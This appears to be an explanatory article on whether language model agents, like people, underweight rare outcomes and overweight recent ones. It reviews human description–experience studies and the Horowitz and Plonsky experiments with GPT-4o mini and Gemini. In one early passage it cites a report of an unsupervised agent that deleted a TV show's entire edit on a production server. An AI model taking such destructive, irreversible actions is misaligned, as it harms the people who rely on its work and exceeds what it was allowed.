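# Do language model agents overweight recent episodes when deciding under uncertainty?

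## The question and the terms it uses

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. A language model agent is one that works through a task step by step, choosing each action based on what came before. Many agents repeat the same job and read a log of earlier runs before deciding what to do next. People who learn about a risk this way, from outcomes rather than stated odds, tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Since about 2025, researchers have been testing whether language models do the same, and whether they do so because they give too much weight to the most recent outcomes.

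Suppose an agent updates a company's customer database every night. It can first make a full backup for $40. If an update fails without a backup, the repair costs $5,000. The log covers the past hundred nights. Updates failed on nights 12 and 70, and the last thirty went well. Tonight the agent reads the log, finds that updates have been running smoothly, and skips the backup.

The usual yardstick for such a choice is expected value, the average payoff an option would bring over many repetitions. To get it, multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results:

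EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The backup costs $40 whatever happens, so its expected value is −$40. Two failures in a hundred nights suggest a failure rate of about 2%, so going without has an expected value of 0.02 × (−$5,000) + 0.98 × $0 = −$100. Skipping the backup is therefore worse by $60 a night. The thirty clean nights do little to change that, because with a 2% failure rate, thirty nights will all be clean more than half the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Putting extra weight on recent outcomes is an error only when the odds are stable. If an engineer had replaced a faulty disk on night 71, the odds would have changed and the agent would be right to favour the later nights.

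The failed update is a rare event, meaning an outcome of low probability, usually 10% or less, that is large enough to change which option is better. A 2% chance of a $50 repair would not qualify, because nobody should pay $40 a night to avoid it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work. The incident illustrates how much damage one bad run can do, but it is not evidence that the agent gave recent runs too much weight.

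### Description and experience

If someone had told the agent "each update has a 2% chance of failing", it would have faced a decision from description, where the payoffs and probabilities are stated. Because it has only the log, it faces a decision from experience, where it has to work out the odds from observed outcomes. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives whether to back up a hard drive as one of its everyday examples of a decision from experience.

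One of their gambles has nearly the same shape as the backup problem. A person either loses 3 points for certain or takes a 10% chance of losing 32 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The expected values are −3 and −3.2, so the sure loss is slightly better. Twenty-five students read those numbers on a screen and chose once. Another twenty-five saw two buttons and no numbers. Each press showed one outcome drawn from that button's payoffs, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing a button for real money. Of those who read the description, 64% took the sure loss. Of those who had only the buttons, 28% did. (Hertwig and colleagues counted anything up to a probability of 20% as rare, a cut-off they called somewhat arbitrary.)

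Researchers can give a language model the same two versions, and also one in between. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, showed models a gamble either as stated odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. A model given the list had to infer the odds, but it had made none of the choices that produced the payoffs. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, instead had models choose 100 times in a row and see the result of each choice. The database agent reads a written record, like the models given a list, but the choices in that record were made by the agent itself or by earlier runs of it.

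### What the agent can learn from

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A test of risky choice only needs a model that makes a series of choices and sees their results, so tools are optional. An episode is one past trial or run, including the choice made and the outcome seen. For example, night 70 is one episode, and its failed update is the outcome.

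Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix how it responds to any given text. Between night 70 and night 71, the agent's weights stay the same and only the text given to the model changes. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes this ability to do well in a new setting without further training as in-context reinforcement learning, and credits the term to work by Laskin and colleagues in 2022. In the version that *Semantic Bandits* (2026) describes, a model makes a series of decisions and adapts only through the rewards that appear in its context.

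An outcome missing from the context therefore cannot affect the choice, unless something else in the text reflects it. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is limited, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as it fills up. Developers get around the limit by having the agent keep notes in a separate file, or by having a model summarise a long history and start afresh from the summary. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A failure on night 12 seems to be such a detail. If the summary drops it, or if the operator keeps only the last thirty nights to save space, even a model that gives every line equal weight cannot take the failure into account. The record itself is then skewed towards recent events, and a different model would not correct it. This is less of a worry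 in laboratory tests. Ge and colleagues point out that a history of a hundred payoffs takes up only a small part of a window like DeepSeek-Chat's, which holds 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Which outcomes the agent sees also matters. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, distinguish full feedback, where the chooser sees the payoff of every option after each choice, from partial feedback, where the chooser sees only the payoff of the option taken. The backup problem is close to full feedback, because making a backup doesn't affect whether the update succeeds, so the agent can work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. An agent choosing between two suppliers usually has partial feedback. If it drops one supplier after a late delivery, it won't find out whether the delay was a fluke.

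Finally, developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and conversational models to answer directly. Ge and colleagues compared how 20 models chose between gambles and found that their choices split them into these two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in the reasoning group and mostly took the option with the higher expected payoff. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were in the conversational group, and their choices shifted with the order of the options and with whether the gamble was about gains or losses. A result for one kind of model is therefore weak evidence about the other.

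### Three claims that are easy to run together

If we say the agent skipped the backup because it overweighted recent nights, we are making three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the agent gave too much weight to the last thirty nights. The second is that this led it to rate failure as unlikely. The third is that this low estimate led it to skip the backup, which left the company exposed.

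When the odds are stable, each of n observations should get a weight of 1/n. Hertwig and Erev use "recency" to mean that later observations get more weight than this. In the database log, each of the hundred nights should get a weight of one hundredth.

An agent underweights a rare event when it chooses as if the event were less likely than it is. The term describes the agent's choices, not the probability it would give if asked. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that people can overestimate the probability of a rare event when asked and still underweight it when choosing. Szollosi et al. (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, re-examined this puzzle and concluded that people's beliefs and choices do agree with each other, although neither need match the actual odds. In either case,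 asking an agent how likely a failure is does not replace observing what it does.

Underpreparing is a claim about protection, namely that the agent spends less on guarding against a severe loss than the risk justifies.

Recency can produce underweighting of rare outcomes. Horowitz and Plonsky gave their models a choice, with full feedback, between a sure 0 and a risky option that paid +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The sure 0 is better because the risky option has an expected value of −0.1. But an agent that picks whichever option did better on the previous trial would take the risky option 90% of the time, and someone who looked only at its overall choice rate would say that it neglects the rare loss. Horowitz and Plonsky concluded that the two models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were doing something like this. Both are conversational models from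 2024, so the conclusion needs fresh tests before anyone applies it to current agents.

But recency doesn't always make an agent underweight rare events. If an agent with a log of two hundred episodes gives the later hundred somewhat more weight than the earlier hundred, a loss with a 10% probability will still appear about ten times in the half it favours, which is enough for the agent to take the loss into account. Even extreme recency can cause overweighting as well as underweighting. An agent that looks only at the previous trial behaves as if the loss were impossible after about nine trials in ten, and as if it were certain after the other one. Its implied probability averages 10% over time, but it underweights the loss most of the time and greatly overweights it just after it happens. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports a case of such overweighting, in which the more reliable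 of two tools failed once by chance and some models that read a lesson written about that failure became more likely to pick the worse tool.

Underweighting can also occur without recency. An agent might base each choice on five past episodes picked at random from the whole log. In the gamble with the −10 loss, five random episodes contain no loss 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the risky option then looks like a sure gain. If any of the five is a loss, their average is −1.2 or lower and the agent chooses the safe option. It therefore takes the worse option in 59% of its choices. This is reliance on small samples, and it may be closer to how people choose, since Hertwig and Erev note that several later studies with people found little or no recency. A model could also overweight old evidence. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes models that nearly always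 picked the same option first and, after a few early wins, stayed with it, although the other option won equally often. Such an agent could ignore a rare loss because it had settled on an option too early.

Whether underweighting a risk leads to underpreparing for it depends on prices. In the database example, the backup pays for itself whenever the chance of failure is above 0.8%, which is $40 divided by $5,000. An agent that chooses as if the chance were 1% underweights the 2% risk by half but still makes the backup every night. It stops only when its implied probability drops below 0.8%. A calm stretch also doesn't always lead an agent to prepare less. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models play the managers of firms. One small IT firm in a quiet market with no recent accidents bought thirty days of cover to "sleep better". This is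 a single decision, and the model also had information about the firm's heavy dependence on its technology, so past outcomes weren't its only evidence.

An agent can also underprepare without misjudging the odds. It may be following an instruction to keep costs down, or assuming that another system already makes backups. It is therefore hard to tell from a skipped backup alone why the agent skipped it, and the remedy depends on the reason. A count of all past failures at the top of the log might help an agent that reads mainly the last few lines, but it would not help one that is following an instruction to save money.

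### Why repeated action makes it matter

If an agent made only one choice, misjudging rare events would usually go unnoticed and would often do no harm. But an agent that works from its own log later reads the results of its earlier choices. When the database agent skips the backup, the night goes well 98 times out of 100, and each good night adds another clean run without a backup to the log, so the evidence for skipping seems to grow even though the risk hasn't changed.

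Some agents also turn outcomes into advice for themselves. Nakayashiki lists several such systems, including Reflexion, which keeps written reflections after failed attempts, and ReasoningBank, which draws strategies from both successes and failures. A lesson such as "backups are unnecessary for routine updates" could outlast the log entries it came from, and an agent that later read the lesson without the log could not tell that it was based on thirty nights when, by luck, no backup was needed.

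Someone who wants to know whether a particular agent overweights recent episodes would do best to start with the human findings, which supply a benchmark and most of the tasks. The next steps are to run the repeated-choice task and estimate how quickly the model discounts old evidence. That estimate can mislead, because a model that tends to repeat its last choice or favours the option listed first can appear to react to recent outcomes, so each of these explanations needs a separate test. Protective decisions also need their own test, with a loss severe enough to matter and a price on the precaution. After that, it makes sense to let the agent carry its memory from one run to the next, and to try remedies once it is clear which of the three claims holds.

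## How people treat rare events they learn about from experience

When psychologists began comparing decisions from description with decisions from experience in the early 2000s, nearly everything they knew about risky choice came from experiments in which researchers told participants the odds. Hertwig and colleagues cite a review of 226 choices between a gamble and a sure payoff, and the experimenters described the payoffs and probabilities in every one.

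The leading account of such choices is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people don't multiply each payoff by its probability, as the expected value formula does. They multiply a subjective value of the payoff, v(x), by a decision weight, w(p), and add up the results:

V = w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)v(xₙ)

Kahneman and Tversky concluded from participants' choices that people give small probabilities too much weight. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, give an example from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work, in which 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The two options cost the same on average, so the rare loss seems to have counted for more than its probability warranted. The same tendency would explain why people buy both insurance and lottery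 tickets.

### The same gambles without the odds

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, had people learn the odds by choosing. Participants repeatedly pressed one of two unmarked buttons and saw what it paid. In one problem, the first button paid 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise paid nothing, which was the rare event. The second always paid 3. Participants chose the first button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky had described the same gamble to people, only 20% took it.

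Barron and Erev's participants made hundreds of choices instead of one, so the two experiments differed in more than the source of the odds. Someone who will play a gamble 400 times can expect the bad outcomes to average out, and might reasonably take more risks. To separate the effect of repeated play from that of learning the odds by experience, Hertwig and colleagues had people sample freely and then choose only once. They used six of Barron and Erev's gambles and 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, each of whom faced three. A point was worth 2 cents, so even the worst outcome, −32, cost only 64 cents.

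The table gives the share of choices that went to the option with the rare outcome, listed in the first column. The figures for repeated choice are averages over 400 trials and 48 people, and come from Blavatskyy (2003), *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Odds described | Free sampling, one choice | Repeated choice |
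|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8, else 0 | 3 for sure | 0 (bad) | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| −32 with probability 0.1, else 0 | −3 for sure | −32 (bad) | 36% | 72% | 60% |
| −4 with probability 0.8, else 0 | −3 for sure | 0 (good) | 72% | 44% | 40% |
| 32 with probability 0.1, else 0 | 3 for sure | 32 (good) | 48% | 20% | 28% |
| 4 with probability 0.2, else 0 | 3 with probability 0.25, else 0 | 4 (good) | 64% | 44% | 51% |
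| 32 with probability 0.025, else 0 | 3 with probability 0.25, else 0 | 32 (good) | 64% | 12% | 30% |

(For the −4 gamble, Blavatskyy's text credits the 60% majority to the gamble, although the surrounding argument requires it to belong to the sure −3. The second reading also reproduces the correlation of 0.93 that Hertwig and colleagues report between the two experiments, and the first does not.)

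In every row, people who sampled the outcomes gave the rare one less influence than people who read the odds. They chose an option more often when its rare outcome was bad and less often when it was good. The difference, called the description–experience gap, averaged 36 percentage points and was small enough to be due to chance only in the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. It appeared after a single choice, so repeated choices can't be the whole explanation.

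Blavatskyy pointed out that a simple rule, picking the option that is more likely to pay more than the other, predicts what most of Barron and Erev's participants did. It matches the majority choice in all seven problems where it makes a prediction. In the eighth, each option beats the other 20% of the time, and participants split 51% to 49%. How much an option wins or loses by doesn't matter under this rule, so a loss of 32 counts no more than a loss of 4. The rule also doesn't involve memory or recency. A high rate of risky choice is therefore weak evidence of how a person or a language model arrived at it.

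### Did people ever see the rare event?

One explanation is that many participants never saw the rare event, or saw it too rarely. In the study by Hertwig and colleagues, students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times before choosing, or about seven times per button. Eighteen of the 25 students given a button with a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw the 32, so they had little reason to choose that button.

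When people learn about a rare event from a small sample, more of them see it too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical 1,000 people who each press a button 20 times, where each press produces an event with probability 0.1. The expected number of events is two, and about 285 people will see exactly two, 323 will see more, and 392 will see one or none. The average is still two, because some people see many more than two. But if each person acts on their own sample, more people will underrate the event than overrate it. In the actual experiment, 78% of people saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

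The students' choices also followed what they had seen. One gamble had a 10% chance of losing 32. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error accounts for almost the whole effect. They reanalysed the students' choices using the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true odds, and found that ordinary prospect theory fitted well. On this view, the students treated rare events as everyone else does, but had unrepresentative samples. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, added that a description such as "a 10% chance of 32" reveals which outcomes are possible, whereas someone who has drawn seven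 zeros doesn't know that the 32 exists.

If they are right, we can learn little from the human findings about an agent with a complete record. The database agent's log contains both failed updates, so a lack of observed failures can't explain why it skipped the backup.

Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) tested whether the description-experience gap disappears when people's samples match the true odds. Participants drew a large, fixed number of outcomes without replacement, so everyone saw the rare event exactly as often as its probability implied. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) reports that the gap was still 18.7 percentage points in one experiment and 22.7 in the other.

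Other ways of reducing sampling error gave gaps from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted average of 14.8. Some of the low figures may be misleading. Gaps of 4.8 and 10 points came from a method in which researchers describe to a second person the exact frequencies that a first person sampled. If the first person never saw the rare 32, the second person reads a choice between 0 for certain and 3 for certain. Both will take the 3, which shrinks the gap but isn't evidence of how people treat rare events.

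Wulff and colleagues also pooled the raw data from 80 data sets, with about 45,000 decisions from experience by 4,400 people and 31,000 decisions from description by 2,200. The gap across comparable data sets averaged 9.7 points, much less than the 36 in the original experiment. When people chose between a gamble and a sure payoff, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare event became rarer. It almost disappeared when they chose between two gambles. The backup problem is a choice between a fixed cost and a small chance of a large loss, so it is the kind of problem where people show the larger gap.

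Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials where people chose how much to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome. To test whether the gap persisted without sampling error, Wulff and colleagues selected 3,681 trials in which the frequencies a person saw were within a tenth of the true ones (9% to 11% for a true frequency of 10%). Six gambles had enough of these trials to analyse separately, and the gap remained in five.

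So Fox and Hadar seem to have been right about the main cause but wrong that almost nothing else is involved. Experience also changes the choices of people who already know the odds. In an experiment that Erev and Marx describe, participants read that they could take 2 for certain or a gamble that paid 101 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. Both options are worth 2 on average. In the first five trials, before any feedback, people took the gamble 55% of the time. Once they could see the outcomes, the rate fell to 41%, although the outcomes added nothing to what they had read about the odds. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev writes that once people get feedback, the majority choose as though the rare event will never affect them.

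The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. People may give experienced frequencies too little weight, but Wulff and colleagues found 12 published analyses that reported such underweighting and 14 that reported overweighting. The tasks and the methods of estimating the weights differed across these analyses, so the results are hard to compare.

### Recency and the decision to stop looking

Recency could explain part of the remaining gap. Hertwig and colleagues tested this by splitting each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half. Students chose the button with the higher average in the earlier half 59% of the time, and the button with the higher average in the later half 75% of the time.

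Other researchers had mixed results. Of 21 data sets that Wulff and colleagues list, ten showed recency, nine showed no effect of order, and two showed earlier draws counting for more. When they reanalysed the raw data, they found that if participants decided when to stop drawing, later draws predicted the final choice better than earlier ones, by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points, but that both predicted it equally well when the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

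This may mean that much of the apparent recency comes from how people end a search. Suppose someone presses two buttons until one looks clearly better. After a few good payoffs from the left button, the person stops and chooses it. The last draws will then agree with the choice even if the person weighted every draw equally, because those draws led the person to stop. Another possibility is that people who can stop at any moment revise their opinion after each draw, and that this favours the newest outcome. Wulff and colleagues did not find either explanation fully satisfying.

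A language model that reads a finished log is more like the participants who had no control over the number of draws. Those participants showed no recency, so if a model gives more weight to the last lines of a log when the odds are stable, this research has not established that people do the same. The comparison is different for a model that makes a hundred choices in a row, because it sees each new outcome before making the next choice.

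### Choosing on the basis of a few outcomes

Reliance on small samples can make people underweight rare events even after seeing them many times. For example, someone may have seen many outcomes of Horowitz and Plonsky's gamble, which offers a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −10, against a sure 0. They might decide by recalling k of those outcomes at random and taking the gamble if the recalled outcomes average above zero.

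If j of the k outcomes are losses, their total is

(k − j) × 1 + j × (−10) = k − 11j

The total is positive only when j is smaller than k/11. For any k up to 10, a single recalled loss makes the person decline the gamble, so the chance of taking it is the chance of recalling no losses, 0.9ᵏ. That chance falls from 90% when k is 1 to 59% when k is 5 and 35% when k is 10, so within this range more memory leads to better choices.

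At k = 11, one loss and ten gains cancel out exactly. At k = 12, one loss and eleven gains leave a total of +1, and the person takes the gamble despite remembering the loss. The chance of recalling either no loss or one is

0.9¹² + 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.28 + 0.38 = 0.66

Someone who recalls 12 outcomes makes the worse choice almost twice as often as someone who recalls 10. Worse choices become more frequent whenever the number of recalled outcomes passes a multiple of 11, because the sample can then include one more loss and its average will still favor the worse option.

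| Outcomes recalled (k) | Most losses that still leave a positive average | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 59% |
| 10 | 0 | 35% |
| 12 | 1 | 66% |
| 21 | 1 | 36% |
| 23 | 2 | 59% |
| 100 | 9 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 16% |

The rate eventually approaches zero, but slowly. The gamble loses only 0.1 per trial on average, while its individual outcomes differ by 11, so it takes a very large sample to show reliably which option is better.

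Horowitz and Plonsky gave this gamble to people as well as to language models, and the people took it 71% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show how many outcomes they recalled, even though it is close to the 73% expected if they recalled three each time. Recalling four outcomes and recalling twelve both give a rate of 66%, and a group in which some people recall one outcome and others recall ten could produce almost any rate in between. The same caution applies to inferring how much of the log a model uses from its overall choice rate.

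The chance of taking the gamble is 59% whether the person recalls the last five outcomes or five random ones, because each outcome is independent of the others. The two methods differ in when the person avoids the gamble. Someone who relies on the last five outcomes will refuse it for five trials after every loss, while someone who recalls five at random from a hundred will hardly react. If a new loss raises the count from 10 in 100 to 11 in 100, the second person's chance of taking the gamble drops from 59% to 56% (0.89⁵). To tell the two methods apart, a researcher has to look at what people choose just after a loss.

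*On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) compared the two explanations using the choices of 246 online workers in a task that imitated a tax on risky behaviour. In one version, participants chose between a sure 0.6, a moderately risky option that paid 2 minus the tax but cost 20 with probability 0.03, and a reckless option that paid 1.5 but cost 20 with probability 0.06. Raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 made the sure payoff the best option on average, but it also raised the rate of accidents (losses of 20) from 2.6% of trials to 3.8%. After the increase, the moderate option paid only 1.2 on a trial without an accident, so the reckless option's 1.5 looked better to anyone who wasn't thinking about accidents.

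Spektor and Wulff had explained these results by recency in 2021. In their model, each new payoff replaces a fixed share of a running estimate of the option's value. When they fitted it to each participant, about 32% seemed to replace at least 85% of the estimate every time, which would mean they remembered almost nothing but the last trial. Erev and colleagues kept the rest of the model but used the average of a few randomly recalled trials instead of the running estimate. They used each person's choices at some tax levels to predict that person's choices at another. Random recall gave the better prediction for 64% of participants.

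Random recall also came closer to the amount of recency in the data. People chose an option about 16 percentage points more often after it had given the best payoff than after it had not. The running-estimate model predicted a difference of 41 points, while random recall predicted roughly the right difference, since the last trial is sometimes among those recalled. The recency model still did better for more than a third of the participants, and some of them may really have been following the latest outcome.

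### What people do after a rare loss

People's choices on the trials after a rare loss give the clearest evidence against simple recency. Horowitz and Plonsky recruited 110 people online, with at least 25 for each of four tasks, and compared their choices with those of an imaginary player who always picks whichever option did better on the previous trial. In the gamble with the −10 loss, the choices matched 67% of the time. People who took the gamble 71% of the time regardless of the last outcome would have matched the player just as often (0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1 ≈ 0.67), so the 67% figure is not evidence of substantial recency.

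The last outcome did affect them, but not always in the expected direction. Participants who had just taken the gamble and lost 10 switched to the safe option 33% of the time, compared with 22% after a gain. But participants who had just played safe were more likely to switch to the gamble after seeing it lose. They switched 58% of the time when the gamble would have cost them 10, compared with 48% when it would have paid.

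In *On surprise, change, and the effect of recent outcomes*, Nevo and Erev (2012) had already found this effect, known as "surprise triggers change", in laboratory experiments and stock market data. An unexpected outcome makes people less likely to repeat their last choice, even when it shows the choice was good. People switched away from an option after it paid unexpectedly well, and also after learning that the alternative had turned out unexpectedly badly. In Horowitz and Plonsky's data, switches to and from the gamble largely cancel out. Weighting the switching rates by how often people took the gamble shows that they chose it about 64% of the time just after a loss and 69% just after a gain.

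Nevo and Erev also found that all outcomes before the latest one had a similar effect on later choices. If people discounted the past gradually, an outcome from two trials ago should count for more than one from twenty trials ago.

After a rare outcome, people's sensitivity to it falls and then rises again, a pattern called the wavy recency effect. Erev and Marx show this in data from two experiments in which 128 people in total chose between a sure 0 and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. People responded least to the rare outcome three trials after it happened, and their sensitivity peaked 11 to 16 trials after it. Horowitz and Plonsky's participants also took the gamble most often three trials after a loss.

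If a person with these habits ran the nightly database job and an update failed on night 70, they would be most likely to skip the backup around night 73 and most likely to make a backup between nights 81 and 86. Simple recency predicts that they would be most cautious on night 71 and steadily less cautious afterwards.

Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev proposed an explanation in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015). They suggested that people look for earlier moments that resemble the present one, including the sequence of outcomes that led up to it, and choose what worked best then. Erev and Marx give an example from trial 64 of the gamble with the −10 loss. If the last three outcomes were all gains, about 44 earlier moments match. The average outcome that followed them is about as likely to be negative as positive, so the person has no strong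 reason to take the gamble. If one of the last three outcomes was a loss, fewer than five earlier moments match. Often none of these was followed by another loss, and the chance that the gamble looks profitable rises to about 60%.

On this account, people rely on small samples because few past moments resemble the present one, not because they have forgotten the rest. This gamble has no patterns, so searching for them loses people money. But Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev showed that in many environments where the odds change, matching the recent sequence works better than following the latest outcomes. They also found that the wave in real data was larger than their matching rule predicted, and added the assumption that people sometimes respond to trends instead.

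Whether a rare event produces a wave can depend on whether people see the payoffs of options they didn't choose. In *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), Plonsky and Erev found that rare gains produce a wave with or without this full feedback. People choose the risky option fairly often on the next trial, least often on the one after, and then increasingly often for about 15 trials. Rare losses produce a wave only under full feedback. With partial feedback, people who avoid an option after a loss may never learn that the loss was a fluke. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, and it can lead people to give a rare loss too much weight. A model that drops a supplier after one late delivery could therefore be acting as people do under partial feedback, even though the same people would soon return to the gamble if they could see its payoffs.

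*On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience* (Yang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the largest collection of data on this behavior so far, covering 3 million choices by 8,000 people from 139 studies using 12 different designs. Earlier researchers had found that after a rare gain, people are sometimes more likely to repeat a choice (positive recency) and sometimes more likely to abandon it (negative recency). Yang and colleagues use the pooled data to work out how the direction and size of this effect change from trial to trial. A single recency score averages over these changes, so it could be near zero even for a group that reacts strongly on every trial. A comparison of a language model with people should therefore record how often each takes the risk on each of the first twenty or so trials after the rare event.

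The human results may also not apply to severe losses. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues note that people typically overestimate how often extreme outcomes occur, but choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. A disastrous loss is both rare and extreme, so the two tendencies conflict. Most of the evidence above comes from losses worth a few cents, so it is a better guide to how people learn than to how they would treat a $5,000 repair.

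## Running a repeated-choice test on a language model

The simplest way to compare a language model with people is to give both the same repeated choice. Horowitz and Plonsky did this in March 2025 with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people. Their procedure is easy to copy, and in one of their results, looking only at the overall choice rate would lead to the wrong explanation.

### The tasks and the instructions

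Each run consisted of 100 choices between options A and B, whose odds were fixed but not stated. Each person or model run faced only one of four tasks.

| Task | Option A | Option B | How the payoffs are linked | Expected value, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 0 for sure | +1 with probability 0.9, −10 with probability 0.1 | No link | 0 and −0.1 |
| Rare gain | 0 for sure | −1 with probability 0.9, +10 with probability 0.1 | No link | 0 and +0.1 |
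| Matched payoffs | 6 with probability 0.5, else 0 | 8 with probability 0.5, else 0 | Both pay on the same trials | 3 and 4 |
| Opposed payoffs | 6 with probability 0.5, else 0 | 9 with probability 0.5, else 0 | Exactly one pays on each trial | 3 and 4.5 |

Using both rare-event tasks helps distinguish underweighting of rare events from a general attitude to risk. Someone who likes risk would often take the gamble in both tasks, and someone who dislikes risk would tend to avoid it in both. Someone who underweights the rare event would gamble too much when that event is a loss and too little when it is a gain.

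The other two tasks have no rare events, and B is better on average in both. With matched payoffs, B never pays less than A, so people usually learn quickly to choose it. With opposed payoffs, A pays more half the time, and people learn slowly. Psychologists call this difference the correlation effect. The opposed task is also a good test of recency, because anyone who chooses whichever option paid more last time will choose B only about half the time.

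Horowitz and Plonsky used the same introduction to tell people and models that there would be many trials, and that in each they should pick A or B, after which they would see both payoffs and receive the one they had picked. People clicked a button, while the models had to reply with a single character, which left no room to work out an average before answering. A model that replied with anything else had to try again, and Horowitz and Plonsky discarded a run after seven invalid replies in a row.

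The two models received their history in one of two formats. In the chat format, earlier trials were the earlier messages in the conversation. In the log format, every new prompt also restated all past trials as a numbered record, with the choice, its payoff and what the other option would have paid. Each of the four combinations of model and format completed 40 runs of each task, for a total of 640 runs and 64,000 choices.

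The people earned £0.75 and could win a bonus of £0.50. Their chance of winning rose linearly with their points, so the best plan was to maximise expected points, whatever their attitude to risk. Expected value is therefore a fair standard for them, but slightly less fair for the models, which had to infer that more points were better because there was no goal in the shared introduction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, avoided this problem by telling their models to maximise total reward.

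### What the models chose

The table shows how often each group chose B. The last column gives the rate for an imaginary player who picks whichever option did better on the previous trial, or flips a coin after a tie.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, chat | GPT-4o mini, log | Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | Gemini 1.5 Flash, log | People | Last-winner player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 82% | 90% | 85% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
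| Rare gain | 49% | 33% | 14% | 16% | 28% | 10% |
| Matched payoffs | 59% | 77% | 67% | 96% | 91% | 75% |
| Opposed payoffs | 51% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 65% | 50% |

In the rare-loss task, the models took the losing gamble 74% to 90% of the time, compared with 71% for people. In the rare-gain task, the models took the winning gamble 14% to 49% of the time, compared with 28% for people. Every group therefore leaned towards underweighting the rare event. Horowitz and Plonsky add that the models were mostly further from the best choice than people were. This was true of all four set-ups in the rare-loss task, but only of Gemini in the rare-gain task, where GPT-4o mini took the winning gamble more often than people did.

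A model can choose the losing gamble without any error of memory. The options in the rare-event tasks differ by only 0.1 points a trial on average, or 10 points over a 100-trial run, while the gamble's total over a run has a standard deviation of 33 points. Someone who took the −10 gamble every time would finish ahead of the sure 0 in 45% of runs. A player with a perfect memory, who always picked the option with the better average so far, would take the gamble on a little under half of the trials. A rate of 45% would therefore not have been a sign of bias, but the models' rates of 74% to 90% are well above that.

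Because the difference is small, a model also loses few points by choosing badly. Taking the gamble 90% of the time earns an average of 9 points less over a run than always playing safe. The task can show which rule a model follows, but it gives little evidence of how much harm that rule would do when the stakes are higher.

Most groups improved little with practice. Horowitz and Plonsky divided each run into five blocks of 20 trials and found that choice rates usually stayed about the same across blocks. In the rare-loss task, people and Gemini with the log improved somewhat, but they still took the gamble on more than half of the trials in the last block.

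### Reading the choices in order

Many different rules can produce the same choice rate, so the next step is to look at what agents choose after a rare outcome. For each trial on which the gamble produced its rare outcome, whether or not the agent had taken it, a researcher records how often agents take the gamble one trial later, two trials later, and so on. Horowitz and Plonsky followed choices for 20 trials. Forty runs of the rare-loss task contain about 400 losses, enough for a fairly clear curve of how the choice rate changes with the number of trials since a loss.

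Different rules predict different curves after a −10 loss:

| Rule | Takes the gamble 1 trial later | 2 to 5 trials later | 6 or more trials later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the last winner | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Average the last five outcomes | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Average five outcomes picked at random from a long record | Just under 59% | Just under 59% | Just under 59% |

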